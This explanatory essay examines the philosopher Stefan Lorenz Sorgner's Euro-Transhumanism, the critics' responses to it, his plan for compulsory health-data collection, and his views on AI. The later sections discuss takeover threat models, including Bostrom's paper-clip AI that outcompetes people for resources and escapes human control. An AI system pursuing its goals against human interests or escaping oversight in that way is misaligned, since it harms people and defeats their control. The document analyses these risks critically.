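- lets people change their bodies as they wish, without a common ideal of perfection
- prefers social liberalism to libertarianism
- expects more from biotechnology than from digital technology, and doubts that superintelligence is near

Sorgner also replaces utopias with "visions". Pursuing a utopia, as he uses the word, means making sacrifices now for a perfect society that will never arrive, and he cites the Third Reich as a warning. A vision is a goal that current science makes achievable and that people can revise.

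Sorgner dates Euro-Transhumanism to his 2009 article on Nietzsche, but that date seems too early. In their *Introduction* to a collection of 28 essays on his work, Schussler and Balistreri find the first hints of a European transhumanism in a later reply to critics of *On Transhumanism*.

The contrast with classic transhumanism is also too simple. Sorgner describes it as combining Bostrom's concern with existential risk, Peter Thiel's libertarianism and talk of immortality, but these don't have to go together. In *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, Danaher (2023) defends what Sorgner regards as classic transhumanism, yet agrees with him that immortality should not be one of its aims.

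### John Danaher on nihilism

Danaher, who teaches law in Galway, mainly objects to Sorgner's nihilism about truth and values. In the cyborg book, Sorgner argues that a true judgement must correspond to facts, but that a constantly changing world has no stable facts, so every judgement is an interpretation.

Danaher replies that "everything constantly changes" is itself a claim about the world. If it is true, then at least one such claim is true and the nihilism is wrong. If it is neither true nor false, it cannot support the nihilism. Change also doesn't rule out truth, since "I am wearing a blue jumper" can be true one day and false the next.

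In his reply, Sorgner said he meant only fundamental philosophical judgements. He accepted that observations can be true, that one plus one is two by definition, and that science is reliable enough that he isn't afraid to board a plane. He said his own theory is a philosophical judgement and so might also be false, but he saw no contradiction in that.

This deals with the jumper and the charge of contradiction, but it also claims less than the passage Danaher quotes, which covers any judgement about the world. And if constant change is only one interpretation among others, Sorgner has given readers who prefer a different one no reason to accept what he builds on his.

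Danaher's point about values is harder to answer. If "a longer healthy life is good" is no better justified than its opposite, it is unclear why anyone should become a transhumanist, or why Sorgner should write books to persuade them. Sorgner answered that democracy, liberalism and respect for autonomy are widely shared today, and that he wants people to notice how many of their other norms have lost their justification. That may persuade readers who are already liberals. He also called the belief in objective values "highly dangerous", which sounds like a judgement he wants everyone to accept.

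In the 2026 essay, he writes that people in Nigeria sometimes accuse young girls of witchcraft and burn them alive. He thinks an outsider may step in because protecting children is central to the outsider's identity, even though the outsider's values have no better ultimate foundation than the belief in witchcraft. The conclusion is surely right, but the reason is odd. It explains why the outsider would act, but burning a girl is wrong because of what it does to her.

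They also disagreed about pessimism. Sorgner calls himself a "positive pessimist", meaning that he thinks life is mostly suffering but technology can reduce it. Danaher cited surveys in which most people say they are satisfied with their lives. Sorgner countered with the number of Buddhists, Christians and Hindus, whose religions teach that suffering is basic to human life. The surveys are better evidence, since someone can belong to one of these religions and still enjoy life. Their disagreement about utopia is mostly about the word. Danaher means an ideal that a society approaches without reaching, and Sorgner said he wouldn't call that a utopia.

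### Steve Fuller on human biology

Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, thought Sorgner was too cautious about the body. In *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, he called Sorgner's position "cishuman", meaning that only someone born as *Homo sapiens* can count as human. The transhumanists of the 1990s had thought a great deal about moving people from carbon to silicon, and Fuller accused Sorgner of dismissing this because he relied on the current scientific consensus, even though science keeps changing what counts as possible. Fuller also mentioned Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna in his skull that turns light into sound, who campaigns for "cyborg rights" as separate from human rights.

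Sorgner replied that he had deliberately left open whether posthumans will belong to the human species. He doesn't rule out digital persons, but thinks they are unlikely in the near future. He responded to the point about later revolutions in science by asking what else he could base his philosophy on except current science. He regards forecasts about the next hundred years as futurology.

Sorgner is right about species. Fuller's charge isn't consistent, since he writes early on that Sorgner's transhumans might become a biological successor species and later that they may not leave the species of their birth. Fuller's criticism is stronger on prediction, because Sorgner also made a forecast when he said in the podcast that mind uploading would not happen in the next 30, 40 or 50 years.

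### The Latin American symposium

In 2025 Trivent published *Latin America Replies to Transhumanism*, a 195-page symposium on the cyborg book. John Cabot University's *Prof. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner’s Philosophy of Transhumanism Through a Latin American Lens* dates it to May, and Trivent Publishing's *Transhumanism and Latin America* dates it to August. The book contains eight essays and a reply by Sorgner, "Glocal Challenges of Euro-Transhumanism". The essays include Miguel González Vallejos on Sorgner's nihilist ethics, Fabiola Villela Cortés on genetic determinism, and José Díaz Fernández on education from a decolonial standpoint.

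The editor, Nicolás Rojas Cortés of the University of Chile, had already made probably the most important criticism from the region in his 2022 article. He is sympathetic to Sorgner and thinks giving up universal values makes transhumanism less of a North American creed. But he argues that negative freedom is not enough outside Europe. People who lack the basic means to use enhancement gain little when the state stops forbidding it. They need positive freedom, the actual ability to act. He adds that the raw materials for new technology often come from places whose people will not benefit from it.

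Sorgner answered the charge of Eurocentrism in 2026 by repeating his pragmatic case for liberal democracy and adding that he would adopt another system if it proved better. This addresses the worry about imposing values, but not the one about money. His main remedy for unequal access is public health insurance funded from the profits of digital data, which he proposes for the European Union.

### Editorial work

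Sorgner's first edited collections covered music and ethics. He edited *Musik in der deutschen Philosophie* (2003), published in English as *Music in German Philosophy*, with Oliver Fürbeth, and co-edited the handbook on Wagner and Nietzsche in 2008. He later had an editorial role at the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He edits Peter Lang's series Beyond Humanism, which includes *Post- and Transhumanism* (2014), an introduction he edited with Robert Ranisch.

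His main editorial project is the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, which Penn State University Press has published since 2017. Sorgner is its founding editor and editor-in-chief. Like his course in Rome, the journal is subtitled "Philosophy, Technology, Media" and aims to bring together transhumanists and critical posthumanists.

He also edits the book series Posthuman Studies at Schwabe, the Swiss publisher of two of his own books. Nutas edited its seventh volume, *Classical vs. Euro-Transhumanism* (2026), a 580-page collection on whether the two positions conflict or could converge. Schussler has edited another collection on the varieties of transhumanism, *Philosophies of Transhumanism* (Trivent Publishing, 2026), which opens with essays by Sorgner and Natasha Vita-More.

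These journals and series have given a small field regular places to publish, and scholars in Romania, Chile and elsewhere now use Sorgner's vocabulary. But Sorgner edits some of the publications that discuss his ideas, and colleagues who share his interests edit others. A 580-page volume on Euro-Transhumanism in his series is therefore better evidence of his energy as an organiser than of how widely philosophers have adopted the idea.

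## How did Sorgner come to AI ethics, and what does Sorgner say about AI?

Sorgner came to AI through his work in medical ethics, and his early writing on technology was about genes. Digital data later became a major subject for him, largely because researchers can use it to study ageing and disease. Neither his degrees nor his posts involved machine learning, and he seems to have written about AI safety mainly when critics raised it. The biography for his February 2022 FUTURES Podcast interview lists his main research fields as Nietzsche, the philosophy of music, bioethics and "meta-, post- and transhumanism". It doesn't mention AI, although his first course in Rome had covered it.

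The pandemic strengthened his interest in data. In Q Magazine's *70 Years of Transumanism*, a 2021 interview, he said that East Asian countries that used digital data against Covid had done significantly better than countries that focused on privacy. He hoped Europe would learn from this. The comparison is rough because the countries also differed in border controls and experience of earlier epidemics.

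### Carbon-based and silicon-based transhumanism

Sorgner sorts transhumanists by whether they expect the future to depend more on silicon, the basis of computer chips, or on carbon compounds, the basis of living bodies. In his interview with Paić, from about 2022, he defined the technological singularity as the point at which silicon-based algorithms evolve independently of human intervention. Silicon-based transhumanists, such as the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the future of evolution lies mainly in such algorithms. Carbon-based transhumanists care more about what biotechnology can do for people's lives.

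Sorgner favors the carbon-based approach, partly because biotechnology already changes living bodies, while nobody has yet made a living digital entity. On the podcast he praised the then-recent transplant of a genetically modified pig's heart into a man, who lived for about two months afterward. He also hoped that scientists could one day give people the genes that let some whales live for more than 200 years.

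He also thinks the silicon side has the wrong priorities. Some of its members hope for mind uploading. Sorgner told Paić that debates about this resemble medieval debates about how many angels fit on the point of a needle, except that people now speculate from a belief in science rather than in angels. He said mind uploading had "no practical relevance whatsoever" and mostly helped Elon Musk "and his friends" get attention from journalists, and he wanted to talk about privacy instead.

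The comparison with angels is a little unfair, because whether a computer could run a human mind is partly a question about how brains work, and scientists can study that. But Sorgner is right that governments have to make laws about data long before anyone answers that question.

The two categories overlap, because Sorgner links digital technology with the silicon side but wants digital data mostly for its use in biology. He doesn't distrust computers, but he expects more from biology. He said on the podcast that the future might be a "Biological Age", in which digital technologies supply the information that biotechnology needs.

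### The case for collecting everyone's data

Sorgner's main argument about digital technology is in *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*. Blackford, in *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy*, gives a detailed account of it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most people think that more years of good health would improve their lives.
2. Researchers could provide those years if they had enough data on how genes, habits, ageing and well-being affect one another. Doctors could then practise "predictive maintenance", a term from industry, where engineers use data to replace a part before it fails.
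3. The same data are valuable to businesses and governments. China already collects them on a large scale, so if Europe doesn't, it will have to buy them from China and will fall behind economically.
4. Europeans want good health, prosperity and public health insurance, all of which are expensive. Refusing to collect the data is therefore "not a realistic option".

Sorgner calls the result an "internet panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. He expects every country to build one eventually. He also thinks it could lead to totalitarian surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

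To deal with this danger, Sorgner asks why people value privacy, and answers that they mostly fear sanctions. Someone who takes drugs, supports euthanasia or has several partners may want to hide it from the police, an employer or the neighbours. If society stopped punishing and shaming people for things that harm nobody else, they would have less to hide. He therefore thinks people can give up privacy as long as they keep their negative freedom. Without that freedom, whoever holds their data could punish them for how they live.

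Sorgner proposes that a European public institution, rather than private companies, should hold the data. Algorithms would do the routine monitoring, and people could look at the data only in emergencies and other exceptional cases, under strict rules. The income would help pay for public health insurance. He argues that the state would then be charging for a service people want, rather than taking their property.

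Taking part would be compulsory. People would carry implanted radio chips that transmit data about their health. Sorgner compares this requirement to compulsory vaccination, which the state may impose if the risks are minimal and the benefits to society are large. He describes the scheme as, in a way, a "European social credit system".

The second and fourth steps seem the weakest. Large collections of health data are useful, but it doesn't follow that researchers need data on everyone. UK Biobank, for example, has supported a great deal of research with data from half a million volunteers. Vaccination is also a poor comparison, because a vaccine doesn't collect data about the person who receives it.

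### Blackford on privacy

Blackford accepts for the sake of argument that the data would bring medical benefits. His main objection is that people have reasons for wanting privacy other than fear of unjust punishment. Following the legal scholar Daniel Solove, he points out that an illness, a suicide attempt or a period of unemployment can damage someone's reputation even though the person has done nothing wrong.

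People also talk differently among friends. Blackford retells the novelist Milan Kundera's story about the Czech dissident Jan Procházka. After the Soviet invasion of 1968, the police secretly recorded Procházka's conversations with a friend and later broadcast them. This ruined his reputation at first, because in private he had been rude and silly, like anyone else. The public gradually decided that the real scandal was the recording. A more tolerant society would reduce such harm, but people would probably still want somewhere to be silly unobserved.

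Even if tolerance could replace privacy, it might come too late. Surveillance technology can spread within a few years, while attitudes change slowly and sometimes go backwards. Blackford mentions the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end constitutional protection for abortion.

Blackford is more sympathetic to the idea of letting algorithms do the monitoring, since nobody needs to feel ashamed in front of a program. But Sorgner supports the idea with a 2019 study in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and Blackford points out that trusting an algorithm's advice is different from trusting it with your secrets. Voters might also demand that the police get access, first to catch murderers and later to watch people with suspicious opinions.

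Blackford's best example is someone with a strong, lasting desire not to have a chip. Sorgner holds that we shouldn't call someone insane for wanting a healthy leg removed, because people's deepest drives differ. It is hard to see how he can respect that wish but override the wish to stay unchipped. He could answer that the chip benefits everyone, as taxes do, and Blackford admits that even John Stuart Mill allowed the state to compel some contributions to the common good. But the state would then be coercing people into the scheme that negative freedom is supposed to make safe.

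### Umbrello on neutral tools

Umbrello, in *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion*, objects that Sorgner treats technology as a neutral tool that people can use well or badly. His opening example is from a 2022 heatwave in Colorado, when an energy company locked thousands of customers out of their own smart thermostats to save power. The customers had joined the company's rewards programme for the devices. The company couldn't have done this with old-fashioned thermostats. The design of a technology thus affects who can control whom, whatever its owners first intended.

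Umbrello also raises the Collingridge dilemma, which is that we can't know all the effects of a technology until people use it widely, and by then it may be very hard to remove. He finds Sorgner's argument about China uncomfortably close to documents from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Those documents treated China's lead in adopting AI as a threat and included the remark that mass surveillance is a "killer application" for AI.

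Sorgner answered both critics together. He admitted that he was "terribly scared" of abuse and very reluctant to share his own data at present, because the benefits go to the owners of big technology companies. He denied that he regards technology as neutral. He wrote that technologies also change who we are, and that a complete collection of personal data makes authoritarian abuse more likely, though not inevitable. He still thought a European institution was the best available solution. On copying China, he replied that it is perfectly sensible to copy another country's smallpox vaccination.

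This shows that he doesn't think technology is neutral, but it doesn't resolve Umbrello's practical worry. If an authoritarian party won an election, it would inherit a working surveillance system with a chip in every citizen, and Sorgner doesn't explain how anyone would switch it off. The smallpox example doesn't help, because everyone agrees that smallpox vaccination was worth copying, but there is no such agreement about total surveillance.

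Steve Fuller called the plan's administrative demands "incredibly utopian". Sorgner replied that China already has a comparable system and that political cultures can change fast, as when Germany became a liberal democracy after the Third Reich. But Germany also went from democracy to dictatorship within a few months in 1933, and critics of the plan fear that kind of change.

### Nyholm on existential risk

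Blackford noticed that Sorgner gives little attention to the threat of superintelligence in the cyborg book. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea* (2021), Nyholm had already made a similar complaint about *On Transhumanism*. He wrote that Sorgner drew on Bostrom's early, hopeful essays about transhumanism but ignored *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about how advanced AI could escape human control. Nyholm suggested that enthusiasm for new technology without attention to such risks might be the most dangerous idea in the world.

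Nyholm also argued that an AI system doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. In 1983 a fairly simple Soviet computerized warning system nearly helped to start a nuclear war when it wrongly reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and broke protocol by not passing it on as real.

*Entering the Intellectual Discourses on "On Transhumanism"*, Sorgner's reply from about January 2022, discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make paper clips. The AI competes with people for energy and materials, and wins because it is better than they are at achieving its goals. Sorgner called this "a scary thought" but said we were still far from such a system. So far, he wrote, people had mostly built specialised programs, such as those that beat champions at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. His examples were indeed specialised,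 but general-purpose language models have since made his description of AI out of date.

He also doubted that anyone knows what a "strong" AI would have to do, such as whether it would have to play tennis or give massages. This hardly matters for the question of danger, because an AI that could plan, persuade people and break into computer networks would be a serious threat even if it had no physical skills.

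Sorgner agreed that specialised AI can do great harm. For example, a trading program might buy so much Ethiopian wheat that prices rose and people starved. But he said this wouldn't be an existential threat. He said a genetically engineered virus, as infectious as omicron and as deadly as Ebola, would be a more efficient way to kill most of humanity. He thought political institutions should study such dangers, as long as they didn't build a totalitarian state to prevent them or forget the people who are suffering now.

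This is a reasonable list of priorities for someone who thinks strong AI is far away. But it doesn't deal with Petrov's case, where the danger came from connecting a faulty system to nuclear weapons, not from strong AI or a specialised program acting alone.

The warning about totalitarianism is also in tension with Sorgner's plans for data. *Big Data, Digital Authoritarianism, and Transhumanism*, an abstract for a conference paper, discusses him alongside Bostrom, who has suggested that global surveillance might reduce the risk of nuclear war and other threats. Sorgner accepts near-total surveillance to give people longer healthy lives. If democratic controls make that acceptable, it is unclear why they couldn't also make surveillance acceptable to stop someone from making the virus he describes.

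### Does a dangerous AI have to be conscious?

Sorgner was more dismissive in the interview with Paić. He said a digital entity would apparently have to be alive before it could be conscious or have feelings, and that he saw no plausible way for this to happen in the next few decades. He concluded that the singularity "is not near" and that people needn't fear ending up in a zoo run by AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the point about life. Arguments about losing control of AI usually assume a very capable system with the wrong goals, not one that feels anything. Bostrom's paper-clip maker is dangerous because it is effective, as Sorgner himself had explained to Nyholm. His virus is an even clearer example, since a virus isn't conscious and many biologists don't count it as alive. His definition of the singularity doesn't mention consciousness either, and requires only that algorithms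 develop without human intervention.

He may still be right that life is necessary for consciousness, though he gives no argument for it in the interview. The claim affects whether we could wrong an AI, because Sorgner bases moral respect on the capacity to suffer. If only living things can suffer, today's AI systems are not owed that respect on his view. He thinks sufficiently developed AI systems with bodies might one day deserve it, but admits that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the capacity to suffer.

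His case against worrying about a takeover therefore depends on timing. In his reply to Nyholm, Sorgner noted that transhumanists who expect the singularity soon often appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He doubted that AI was on such a path, given what people had built by early 2022, so his argument gets weaker as AI systems improve.

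### Can AI make art?

Sorgner is much more open-minded about AI and art. Marius Markuckas, a critic of his book on posthuman art, doubted that AI can be creative, because human beings made it. Sorgner replied in *On Constructive and Destructive Interferences in the Life and in Art Worlds* that human beings make other human beings too, and some of them become artists. He compared a person's genes to the algorithm of an AI with a body, and the person's surroundings to what the AI takes in through its sensors.

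The main difference he saw was intention, since no AI with a body seemed able to set out to make a particular work. He left open whether this matters. He also thought no work made with deep learning had yet won enough recognition in the art world to be a good test case, though he expected impressive ones soon.

The reply succeeds against Markuckas's argument, since having a maker doesn't prevent anyone from being creative. The comparison between genes and algorithms is less exact. Genes influence how a body grows, and the resulting person has needs and something to lose, which may be part of why people make art. Sorgner would probably take this seriously, since he puts so much emphasis on the body elsewhere.

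### Did his view change?

In August 2025 the Italian magazine *L'Espresso* published Sorgner's essay "Transumanesimo. L'identità aumenta" ("Transhumanism. Identity Expands"). According to John Cabot University's *Overcoming the Biological Limits of Humanity* (2025), he concluded that the risks of extinction, "from climate crises to technological accidents", are real. It is unclear from the university's account whether he meant AI specifically. He had already told Nyholm that human beings could cause their own extinction, so this is at most a change of emphasis. The essay was mainly about politics, including who should own the data from brain chips and other implants.

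*Euro-Transhumanism* (2026) gives AI a more prominent place. One chapter is titled "Generative AI, Digital Data, and Superintelligence" and another "The Case of AI, Art, and Creativity". A third covers Africa, China and the meaning of digital data. John Cabot University's *JCU Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner Publishes New Book* (2026) says he also asks how to protect freedom in societies that depend on data, whether AI can produce art and how AI may change education. Neither the chapter titles nor the university's summary includes his answers.

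The best evidence of his recent view on when superintelligence might arrive is therefore the Italian summary of his 2025 talk, in which he still doubted that it was near. He had apparently become more interested in the subject by 2026, but there is no sign that he had changed his mind.
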